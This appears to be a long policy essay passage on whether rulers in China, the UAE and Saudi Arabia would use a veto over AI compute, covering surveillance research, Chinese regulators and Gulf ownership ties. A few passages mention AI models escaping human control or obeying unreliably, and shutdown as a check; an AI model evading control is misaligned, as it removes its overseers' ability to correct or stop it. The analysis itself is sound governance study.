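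The estimate for AI alone is not very precise, and in some versions of the analysis it only just passes a weak test of statistical significance. Although the police could not control the weather, they did choose where to put the AI. Beraja and colleagues say they do not regard AI as the main source of China's political stability.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reached a similar result with different data. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras without facial recognition reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests seem to have moved a few streets away. The likely explanation is that cameras make people careful about where they stand,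 while facial recognition also gives the police the organisers' names. The city-level finding is an association, so something else about those cities could explain part of it.

On the other side, Carrozza and colleagues point out that recorded dissent in China kept rising as surveillance spread. In 2022, frustration with the covid lockdowns grew into protests that criticised the central leadership directly, despite heavy censorship. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 dissent events that year, 44% more than in 2024. *China Dissent Monitor 2026* recorded 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier, but attributed much of the drop to a censorship campaign that began in February. It estimated that posts about protests had halved on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

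These counts depend on what people manage to post, so neither the rise nor the fall is a reliable measure of protest. The rise is also compatible with the results from *AI-tocracy*, because unrest can increase and still be lower than it would have been without the AI. Not every protest threatens a ruler. In the second quarter of 2026, homeowners led 36% of the recorded protests and workers 24%. A government could tolerate thousands of disputes over service charges and unpaid wages if its AI stopped the few that might grow into a national movement. The evidence does not show whether this is happening.

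Carrozza and colleagues suspect that AI helps aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China built its system over decades, while a government that starts today can buy much of it ready-made. According to African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*, researchers from the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network reported in March 2026 that at least 11 African governments had together put over $2 billion into AI-enabled city surveillance. Some of them, such as Mauritius and Senegal, hold competitive elections.

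All of this concerns surveillance, and facial recognition does not need frontier compute, so a veto over the largest clusters would have stopped none of it. The studies show what rulers want from AI and that they can get some of it, but not how a ruler would use a licensing power. They also suggest that a ruler often does not need threats. About 14% of the facial-recognition firms in *AI-tocracy* had at least one contract with the security services. In the two years after a first contract that followed local unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half. Firms that gain this much will usually cooperate willingly. Beraja and colleagues add that a ruler's lasting demand for AI may make the ruler's promise not to seize the firms more believable. The veto matters most against operators that do not want the work, which may include the companies with the strongest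 models.

### What a selfish ruler would still refuse

A ruler who cared only about staying in power would still want to stop several of the things the public has most reason to fear. If a company tried to take over the state, the ruler would be the first person it had to remove. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials could not lawfully cut off a data centre's electricity quickly, but a ruler whom no court can overrule could send in the police the same evening. Company executives know that such a ruler can act against them. Beraja and colleagues mention that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, spent months in detention after angering the Chinese Communist Party. This power may well be a stronger check on a company planning a coup than anything a democracy has. The ruler will sometimes halt a company on a false suspicion, which costs money, but a successful coup may be impossible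 to undo.

The same self-interest gives the ruler a reason to stop foreign attacks. If another country's intelligence service rented local machines to break into the host country's power grid, the ruler and almost everyone else there would want the ministry to halt the work. The ruler would also want to stop anyone from using the machines to engineer an epidemic, because it would kill the ruler's soldiers and taxpayers, and perhaps the ruler.

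Rulers have a special reason to fear AI that escapes human control. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI will in the long run make authoritarian states "*more* not less insecure". Such states rule largely by punishing people and cultivating loyalty to the nation or the party. An AI agent cannot be imprisoned, does not fear interrogation, can only simulate loyalty, and can move across borders. AI may also take the jobs of citizens who had tolerated the regime because it made them richer. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thinks Beijing has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they endanger the party's hold on power. She reports that a Shanghai laboratory tested five leading models with downloadable weights and found that they already had the basic building blocks of loss of control.

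Veitch's argument seems right about punishment but less convincing about loyalty. A ruler does not need AI to feel loyal as long as it reliably obeys, and a model that obeyed one person would be more useful to that person than soldiers who might refuse orders on moral grounds. But if the model's obedience proves unreliable, switching off the hardware is one of the few sanctions left, and a ruler who understood this would want a reliable way to do it.

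A veto could also help to enforce a treaty. If governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, each would have to make its own companies comply, and a ruler with a licensing ministry could do so without first winning a vote or a lawsuit. No such treaty exists yet. The American and Chinese leaders agreed on a channel for AI safety in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Donald Trump rejected global regulation in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Even with a treaty, the ministry's veto would bind only the companies. The ruler would decide whether the state's own clusters complied, so other governments would need a separate way to check them.

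### How much risk a ruler would accept

This case for the veto assumes that a ruler who fears a catastrophe will refuse the computations that might cause one. But the ruler and the public can fear the same catastrophe and still disagree about how much risk to take.

In an invented example, a ruler has a 60% chance of still being in power in ten years. A powerful new model for the security services would raise this to 80%, unless training it caused a catastrophe that brought down the regime. If the probability of that catastrophe is *r*, the ruler's chance of survival with the model is 80% × (1 − *r*), which is higher than 60% whenever *r* is below 25%. A ruler who cared only about staying in power would accept a one-in-five risk of catastrophe. The public would suffer the catastrophe too and might gain nothing from the ruler's survival, so it would want the ministry to refuse the training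 run at a far lower risk.

If a ruler already has a 95% chance of survival and the model would raise it to 97%, the ruler should refuse any risk of catastrophe above about 2%. On these assumptions, a secure ruler guards against catastrophe better than a less secure one, but is also harder to remove. Real rulers also care about their families, reputation and country, which should make them more cautious than the arithmetic suggests. But they may underestimate the risk if their officials are afraid to bring them bad news.

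### Whose control?

China's official account of the November 2026 talks between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen contained a single line on AI. As Thorbecke quotes it, the two countries should prevent the technology's security risks and keep it "always under human control". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

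This wording rules out control by machines but leaves open which humans are in control. If a president orders armed drones to fire on a crowd and they do, the drones are under human control and a human has made the military decision. The same is true if a single official uses a model to read everyone's messages. The wording would protect the public from an AI system that escapes human control, which is valuable, but not from the person who controls one. The American side did not say which humans it meant either. In the United States, courts and elections can still settle part of that question, whereas in a party-state the party's leaders settle it.

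Governments' conduct gives some support to both sides. In September 2026 China published a new version of its AI safety framework, which according to Thorbecke explicitly added loss of control to the risks it covers. The self-interest argument predicts this, but a policy document shows only what officials worry about, and they have yet to show that they would give up a valuable model because of that worry. The evidence about political control is less ambiguous, because it consists of purchases and orders. Chinese police bought AI after unrest, and the February censorship campaign required platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings". Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites mapping by the Institute of Development Studies in which surveillance cameras cluster where opposition parties organise, and not where ordinary crime is highest, as they would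 if the government mainly wanted to protect the public.

Such governments may still care about catastrophe. A party can sincerely fear runaway AI and also use obedient AI against its critics, since both would follow from wanting to stay in power. But their conduct suggests that the public should expect the veto to help them only where their interests happen to match the ruler's.

### Where ruler and public want the same refusal

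| What a key could stop | Would the ruler refuse? | Would the public want a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| A company using its AI to seize the state | Yes | Usually |
| A foreign state using local compute against the country | Yes, unless the ruler depends on that state | Yes |
| Work on biological weapons | Yes, except in the ruler's own programmes | Yes |
| Training a model that might escape control | Only above a risk that the ruler finds too high | Yes, probably at a lower risk |
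| Training that would break a safety treaty | Yes for companies, less reliably for the state | Usually |
| Ordinary use of AI by rivals, critics or the press | Yes | No |
| Mass surveillance of citizens | No | Usually |
| Replacing soldiers who could refuse an order | No | Yes |

Citizens disagree, and some welcome surveillance that they think reduces crime. In the first five rows, the veto does protect people other than the ruler. It usually also keeps the ruler in power, because a company coup, a foreign attack or an epidemic could end the regime. A citizen who wants to stop a company coup but also wants the ruler gone may therefore have to choose which matters more.

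The veto directly causes harm in the row about rivals and critics, and more widely when the ruler uses the threat of a veto to obtain services. In the last two rows, the ruler does not use the veto. Abolishing it would not stop the surveillance, but might make it easier for an operator to decline to take part.

### What happens without a host veto

Without a host veto, the operator decides what runs on its machines, subject to its home government and its own rules. It can refuse the ruler, as OpenAI did when it banned the accounts. But nobody in the host country has a lawful way to refuse the operator. This may be tolerable while several companies have models of similar strength and their home governments can restrain them. It is much less tolerable if one company pulls far ahead, or if its home government is behind what the company is doing.

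Even without a licensing law, the ruler would have some power over a data centre, because the host state controls the land, the power lines and the police. In an emergency, the law adds some warning, because the ministry has records of what is running where. A technical key could add speed, since on-site generators can keep a data centre running after it loses grid power. It could also add precision, since a well-designed key might stop one computation without shutting down a hospital's systems in the same building. These benefits are real, but a ruler facing a coup would act even without them.

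The law probably makes more difference to everyday pressure on companies, because delaying a licence attracts far less attention than sending soldiers to a data centre. A general licensing power may therefore increase the ruler's leverage over companies more than it protects anyone from catastrophe.

A narrower power could shift that balance. The law could let private computations run unless the ministry orders a halt, require it to publish each order, and make the order lapse after a few days unless renewed. The ministry could still act in an emergency, but it could no longer apply pressure by leaving an application unanswered. The state's own chips should stop unless independent keyholders keep approving their use, because the public has more to fear from a state computation continuing than from it stopping. A ruler who writes the law would have little reason to adopt either rule and, without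 a court to enforce them, could ignore both. The rule on private computations might still help a little, because companies and foreign governments would notice when the ministry broke it.

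## Who would hold the key in China?

No Chinese court could hold the leadership to such a law, but many offices could claim a say in a large training run. No published Chinese rule requires a company to get permission before it trains a model. The state regulates which models companies offer to the public, what technology they send abroad and, increasingly, whether their staff may travel. A training licence is hypothetical, but the offices that would handle it already exist, and how they have treated AI companies so far suggests how they would use it.

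### An imagined application

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on a rented cluster in Inner Mongolia, and a new law requires it to get a licence first.

The party organisation inside the company would be the first to hear of the plan. The Communist Party's constitution requires one wherever three or more members work. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In a private company, the party organisation is meant to ensure that the firm follows the law and party policy. It has no formal right to stop a training run, but it keeps the party informed, and its secretary is often a senior manager. The state can also gain influence as a shareholder. In 2021, state investors linked to the internet regulator took a 1% stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner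 of TikTok, which gave them one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

Local governments would probably support the application. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes provinces and cities competing to attract talent and invest in AI. A national plan from 2022 steers data centres to western regions with cheap land and electricity, including Inner Mongolia. Officials there want the cluster to be busy.

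Several central ministries would then examine the plan. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, would ask about electricity and whether the cluster fits the national plan. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses data centres. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, would ask about the training data and what the model might tell the public. The commerce ministry would take an interest if the company had foreign owners or customers. The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, could object without telling the company why.

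Central ministries and provinces have the same rank, so none can give another orders. If the planning ministry approves and the Cyberspace Administration objects, they must bargain or send the dispute up, first to a vice-premier or the premier and then to the party. The Cyberspace Administration has an advantage because it is also the office of a party commission on internet policy that Xi Jinping chairs. Xi also chairs the party's national security commission, and in 2023 the party added a commission for science and technology.

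| Office | What it could do to the application | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's party committee | Advise and report (it can block a plan only in state firms) | The local party committee |
| Provincial government | Grant or delay land and power | The central government and the party leadership |
| Planning, industry and commerce ministries | Refuse or delay, each in its own field | The premier and the party commissions |
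| Cyberspace Administration | Object to the data, and later block the release | The party commission that it serves |
| Ministry of State Security | Object in secret | The party's national security commission |
| Party commissions | Settle disputes between ministries | The Politburo Standing Committee and Xi |
| Xi Jinping | Approve or stop anything | Formally the party's Central Committee |

A company that lost could ask the ministry to reconsider, and after that either sue in court or ask the State Council, China's cabinet, for a final ruling. Chinese companies sometimes win cases against local offices, but a case against a central ministry over national security would be much less likely to succeed. The law on suing the government bars courts from hearing cases about defence, foreign affairs and other "acts of state", and party committees oversee the judges. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then China's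 chief justice, told courts to resist judicial independence as an erroneous Western idea.

Security review decisions under the 2019 Foreign Investment Law are final and cannot be appealed. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley pointed out in 2022 that it is uncertain how far ordinary administrative law binds the Cyberspace Administration, because it is a party office.

### Powers over models

Model registration is the power closest to a licence. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. By the end of 2024 the agency had registered 302 services. The rules require the services' output to uphold "core socialist values", but exempt models that nobody offers to the public in China. The agency can therefore use registration to block a launch, but not to stop a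 training run or the police from using a model internally.

Later rules reach further into the products. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba switched off the custom agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps before the agency's rules on humanlike AI took effect on July 15. Tencent had already removed a similar feature in June. The companies acted before the agency had to punish anyone, and some users lost their chat histories.

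On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban some exports and restrict others, and companies would need a licence to export a restricted technology. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the proposed bans cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and agents designed for areas such as national defence.

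The restricted list includes a compute threshold, which is new to Chinese law. Rong Zhihui (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, reports that a model's core technology would count as restricted if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or if it ranked among the world's ten most capable. The United States used the same 10²⁶ figure in a 2023 order, since revoked, that made companies report large training runs. The imaginary company in Hangzhou would exceed the threshold. It could still train its model freely, but would have to go through the commerce ministry before transferring it abroad.

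The draft would let foreigners keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). DeepSeek's V4-Pro is in the world's top ten by Rong's account, but the controls would hardly affect it because DeepSeek has published its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is above the size limit and would not have that exemption because it is closed.

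The list is still a draft, but an interim rule is already in force. The commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 (2026) requires exporters to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let control of it pass to a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice, without changing the law. A social media account affiliated with state television announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The rule had appeared only six days earlier, so the requirement seems light so far for favoured companies.

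This export list has served as a veto before. Clifford Chance's *the legal landscape for artificial intelligence in mainland china technology export* recounts that the commerce ministry added personalised recommendation technology to it on August 28, 2020, three weeks after an executive order by Donald Trump, who was trying to force a sale of TikTok. TikTok depends on that technology, so the change gave Beijing a say in the sale, even though all of the app's users are outside mainland China.

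### Powers over owners, chips and people

In its clearest refusal of 2026, China stopped a takeover even though the buyer and the target's headquarters were both outside the country. Manus, which built a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, as Rong reports, and on April 27 China ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). The order came from the planning ministry's office for security reviews of foreign investment, whose decisions are final. In August, Manus announced that the sale was off.

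Beijing controls chip purchases more through hints than through law. Yu mentions procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that push state-linked data centres away from the American chipmaker Nvidia, whose products Chinese officials suspect of containing remote controls. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had told the largest technology companies to stop buying one Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The newsletter writer Jordamøn (2026) says flatly that Beijing blocks the American chips. But Yu finds that imported chips still dominate the top of the market, so companies seem to follow the guidance slowly or only in part.

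The state has also begun to restrict foreign travel by AI staff. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that since September 15, 2026, the state can bar citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told the agency that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". A Bloomberg report from later that month is less certain, as it relies on unnamed sources and is cited here through the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). It says that the founders of well-known AI start-ups now face limits on foreign travel, and that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need Beijing's permission for even a short trip.

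| Power | Standing | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services | In force since 2023 | A launch in China |
| Rules on humanlike AI | In force since July 2026 | Features of a product |
| Licences and bans for 23 AI technologies | Draft, open for comment until November 15, 2026 | Transfer of a model abroad |
| Registration before export | In force since October 2026 | Transfer without notice |
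| Security review of foreign investment | Law, used against Meta and Manus | A foreign takeover |
| Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | In force since September 2026 | A citizen's departure |
| Travel permission for executives' families | Press report, unnamed sources | A relative's trip |
| Guidance against Nvidia chips | Informal, known from press and scholars | Some chip purchases |
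| Licence for a training run | None published | Nothing yet |

Most of these measures make it harder for a company, its technology or its people to leave China. This weakens the threat of leaving, which protected foreign investors in Wang's study. An AI company has lost most of that protection if it cannot sell itself abroad and its founder needs permission to leave the country.

### The case that control is plural

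Scholars of Chinese politics have long doubted that Beijing simply gives orders. In 1988 Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied Chinese decisions on energy projects and found that ministries and provinces bargained for years, because they needed things from one another and, being equal in rank, could not compel one another. Lieberthal later called the system "fragmented authoritarianism". On this view, the company in Hangzhou would face several offices, each protecting its own budget and policy area, and any one of them could stall it.

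Yu similarly describes Chinese AI as "managed pluralism". In an official slogan, the government builds the stage and companies put on the show. The state plans electricity, data centres, chips and the training of engineers, then lets companies and regions compete using what it has built.

The export draft fits this pattern. Officials began closed-door talks in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks and the planning ministry took part. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies in the discussion. The October draft is close to the mild end of that range. It would grant automatic licences for open-source releases and for Chinese companies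 that run their own data centres abroad. A ministry spokesperson told the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) that officials had listened to the main companies beforehand.

The companies took part in the discussions and got something they wanted, which is decent evidence of bargaining. It is only weak evidence that anyone refused anything, since the leadership may have wanted Chinese models to spread abroad from the start.

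### Where the bargaining stops

On the opposing view, agencies do bargain, but they stop when the top leaders take an interest. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history, and both the Shanghai exchange and the securities regulator had already approved it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had personally decided to halt it.

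Didi, a ride-hailing company, had a similar experience in 2021. According to the same newspaper, the Cyberspace Administration had suggested that Didi delay its New York listing, but no office had forbidden it. Two days after trading began, the agency opened a security review. It soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. Didi accepted the fine and left the New York exchange.

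In both cases, having many offices made the company less safe, because any office could refuse what another had permitted. Several keyholders together therefore have a strong veto over private companies, as they would in any country. They give much less protection against the state, because hardly any of them has authority over computation run by the security services. The Cyberspace Administration can keep Alibaba's chatbot off the market, but nothing in its published powers would let it stop the Ministry of State Security from running a surveillance model.

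The leadership is also likely to care about frontier AI. Cowhig (2026) translated an article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, calls for a "strong security barrier" around the technology. Cowhig's summary of the ministry's warnings includes the fear that cheap machine-written opinion could endanger the party's hold on power. Chen signs the article as secretary of the ministry's party committee, and lists his title as minister after that.

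This makes the agencies' ordinary record a poor guide to their independence. Suppose they handle 1,000 training applications in a year. The leadership has no interest in 990 of them, and the agencies refuse 200 of those. The leadership wants the other ten, which include a model for tracking dissidents, and the agencies approve them all. An outsider would see a refusal rate of 20% and might conclude that the agencies were independent, even though they approved everything the leadership wanted, including the requests the public has most reason to fear.

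Plural control has some value against abuses by officials below the top. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, misused the health-code app that China had introduced against covid. They turned the codes of 1,317 people red, which restricted their movement, because many had lost access to their savings at rural banks and might come to protest. After a national outcry, the city's party discipline commission punished five officials. If Beijing held a key over AI compute, it could stop abuses of this kind before they happened by refusing a provincial police chief's request. But it might not refuse, because the officials in Zhengzhou were trying to prevent a protest, which Beijing also asks of them.

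### From collective leadership to Xi

The value of the final approval depends on how many top leaders have to give it. Under Mao Zedong, one person's approval was often enough. In 1980 Deng Xiaoping blamed the disasters of Mao's later years on the over-concentration of power, and the party gradually adopted rules and habits to prevent a repeat. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two terms. Senior leaders began to retire at a customary age, and the members of the Politburo Standing Committee divided the main fields of policy among themselves. Under Hu Jintao, party leader from 2002 to 2012, the member responsible for security ran the police with considerable independence. If a licence for frontier AI had come before the committee then, several members might have had to agree, and some could have refused safely.

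Xi has dismantled much of this. An anti-corruption campaign, begun when he took office in late 2012, removed rivals as well as many plainly corrupt officials. In 2018 the national legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. The same year, the party upgraded several of its policy groups to permanent commissions, with Xi in charge of the most important. This moved decisions away from the premier's ministries. When he began his third term as party leader in 2022, the Standing Committee contained no obvious rival.

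The change went furthest in the armed forces. In testimony to a commission of the US Congress in 2022, the military analyst Roderick Lee described how civilian actors were removed from the military chain of command. One example is the People's Armed Police, which puts down unrest and guards important sites. It used to answer to both the civilian government and the Central Military Commission, but since January 2018 it has answered only to the commission, which Xi chairs. Local officials who could once call on its troops now have to ask the military for them. If the state ever put soldiers around the largest data centres, they would probably come from this force, and no civilian ministry could order them to keep the ruler's engineers out.

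The generals have not been a counterweight to Xi either. Six served with him on the Central Military Commission when his third term began. By the end of January 2026, the authorities had expelled three of them from the party and put two more under investigation. One of those two was Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, whose family had known Xi's for decades. The commission controls China's nuclear warheads, and its members commanded troops. Zhang looked at least as able to defend himself as anyone else who might hold a key in China, but he apparently could not.

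Scholars disagree about how much has changed. Susan Shirk thinks that the earlier limits were real and that Xi broke them. Joseph Fewsmith argues in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021) that they were never very strong, because Deng had ruled from behind the scenes and other powerful people constrained later leaders more than rules did. On either account, Xi now faces few constraints. But if Fewsmith is right, bringing back the old rules would do little to restore a collective key unless several people were again strong enough to use them.

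### Could the party still refuse its leader?

On paper, the Communist Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, elects the general secretary and could choose another. The party's constitution also forbids personality cults and forbids individuals to decide major questions alone.

The party removed two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, after its elders judged each too lenient towards protesters. But Deng, who held the top military post, was the most powerful man in China both times, and he wanted them gone. The cases show that the party can dismiss a leader who is weaker than someone else in it, though nobody has removed a leader in Xi's position.

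Members who wanted to refuse would also struggle to find one another, because the party's current rules make it hard for them to confer as the courtiers in Myerson's model do. Since 2015, the party has treated "improper discussion" of the central leadership's policies as a disciplinary offence, and it also punishes members for forming factions. Each Politburo member sends Xi a written report on their own work every year, so he receives information from each of them separately, and they need to share very little of it with one another.

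Officials can still delay a leader's plans. In October 2021 a party journal published a speech in which Xi called for progress on a property tax, and the legislature authorised trials. The Wall Street Journal reported strong resistance inside the party, where many officials and their families own homes. The following March, the finance ministry announced that conditions were not right for extending the trials that year. The property market was falling by then, so Xi may have changed his mind for economic reasons. A Chinese keyholder could perhaps block the leader's plan through this kind of delay, without anyone openly refusing.

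Delay of this kind would work best if the chips stopped by default. Even then it would be risky, since the leader would more easily notice a delay to a model he needs this week than a delay to a tax he can postpone.

A disputed succession could quickly change who can veto the use of compute. Xi turned 73 in June 2026 and has no obvious successor. In 1976, less than a month after Mao's death, members of the leadership used the unit that guarded them to arrest Mao's widow and three of her allies. In a similar contest, the ministries and generals with some control over compute would actually be able to refuse one another. Each would also have a strong reason to use it before the others could.

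## Who would hold the key in the Gulf monarchies?

In Abu Dhabi, fewer people would handle an application like the one from Hangzhou. The same small group runs the council that regulates AI, the company that builds the largest data centres and a fund that invests in AI companies. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia also differ from China in that foreign companies supply the chips and often operate the machines, so a Gulf ruler would frequently be using a veto against a foreign company.

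### The sites and their owners

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the presidents of both countries unveiled in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the plan is for 5 gigawatts of capacity on ten square miles. The Emirati AI company G42 builds the campus, and American companies help operate it. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers can use the compute, which gives Washington a say in who uses it.

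The first part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. According to the partners' joint announcement, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 will build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and the first 200 megawatts will start in 2026. The finished cluster would be about as large as the New Carlisle site that topped Epoch AI's ranking in November 2026.

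Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. As a result, officials will probably spread the later phases of the UAE's AI data centre plan over several sites, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They are also considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. A foreign operator would probably know little about what ran there.

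Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, set it up in May 2025 and now owns 51% of it. The state oil company Aramco owns the other 49%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The same article gives Humain's target as 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030. Two months earlier, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) had reported a target of 1.9 gigawatts for the same year. All the data centres in the kingdom had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, so most of the capacity in either target had yet to be built.

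Work has begun on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Humain is also finding foreign customers, including the cloud company Nebius, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026), and an unnamed American company that will get 50 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

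At Stargate UAE, foreign companies run the machines and could refuse an order from the ruler. In Saudi Arabia, a foreign company that rents machines from Humain, a state company, can refuse to do work for the ruler, but it depends on Humain for the machines.

### One chairman, several offices

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the UAE's national security adviser, a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the UAE's president and the ruler of Abu Dhabi. He chairs G42. According to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle*, he also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the country's largest sovereign wealth fund, and MGX, which invests in AI and other technology.

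The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council drives AI regulation in Abu Dhabi. The ruler appoints its eleven members, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it. Three other members sit with him on the boards of both G42 and MGX. The Abu Dhabi Media Office names the council members in *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution* and the board members in *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* and *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX second board meeting*.

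| Person | AI council (regulates) | G42 (builds) | MGX (invests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Chairman | Chairman | Chairman |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Secretary general | Board member | Vice-chairman |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Member | Board member | Board member |
| Peng Xiao | Member | Chief executive | Board member |

These four were a majority of the seven people named at G42's year-end board meeting in 2025. Another was Brad Smith of Microsoft, which owns a minority stake in G42. MGX has also invested in OpenAI, one of the companies that operate Stargate UAE, according to The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals* (2025). The state will also be a large customer. Abu Dhabi wants a fully "AI-native" government by 2027, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expects Stargate UAE to let every UAE government agency connect its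 data to the most advanced models.

The argument for a host-government veto was that the state could stop executives who turned their AI against it. In Abu Dhabi, the official best placed to order this is the chairman of G42. He also heads the AI council, so he would be investigating his own company. As national security adviser, he might want to use the machines for surveillance himself.

The overlap has some advantages. A regulator who also runs the company knows what its machines are doing and could stop a dangerous training run within minutes. An owner also loses money whenever the machines are idle, so he is less likely than an ordinary ministry to hold up work for trivial reasons. But he has no reason to stop anything that suits both the company and the security services.

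Requiring members to leave when the council discusses their own company would not help much. It would remove the chairman, the secretary general and two others, but the remaining seven would include the president's eldest son, and all seven owe their seats to the ruler.

A change of ownership could do more. Hancock reports that G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to keep its access to advanced chips. After such a sale, the regulator would no longer control the builder, although his relatives would still control the land and the police.

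In Saudi Arabia, most of the offices are under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is prime minister and chairs the Public Investment Fund. The fund and Aramco own Humain, but they are hardly independent of each other, because the fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, also chairs Aramco.

The kingdom is also financing Humain's electricity connections. In November 2026 the company signed two loan agreements with the state's National Infrastructure Fund. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), one provides up to $293 million for about 25 megawatts of chips, and the other up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt. A foreign customer at such a site would depend on the Saudi state for the building, the electricity and usually the chips.

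### Could the ruling family refuse?

If anyone inside these states can restrain the ruler, it is probably his relatives. The political scientist Michael Herb argued in *All in the Family* (1999) that Gulf ruling families restrain their rulers fairly well. He compared the Middle Eastern monarchies that survived the twentieth century with those that fell. In Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, the ruler's relatives ran the military, the police and foreign policy. The monarchs of Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Iran mostly kept their relatives out of such posts, and coups or revolutions removed all four between 1952 and 1979.

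Herb attributes the sharing of posts to bargaining over succession. A prince who wants the throne needs his relatives' support and gives them ministries in return. A relative who has spent decades filling a ministry with his own followers is then difficult to dismiss. Princes who lose the contest usually accept the result, because they still get a share and because an open split could make the whole family lose control of the country.

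This goes beyond what Meng and colleagues call a pure spoils transfer, because it gives the relatives power as well as income. In 1964, Saudi princes used that power to depose King Saud, with the support of senior clerics, and put his brother Faisal on the throne. For decades afterwards, three different brothers ran the National Guard, the defence ministry and the interior ministry. If a Saudi AI cluster had needed all three men's signatures in 1990, the king could not have counted on getting any of them.

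Events since 2017 cast doubt on how reliable this check is. In June 2017 King Salman replaced Crown Prince Mohammed bin Nayef with his own son Mohammed and removed bin Nayef as interior minister. The New York Times reported that court officials had summoned bin Nayef to a palace in Mecca, taken his phones and pressed him through the night until he gave up his posts. Saudi officials denied this. A council of senior princes, which an earlier king had created to settle successions, approved the change with 31 of 34 votes.

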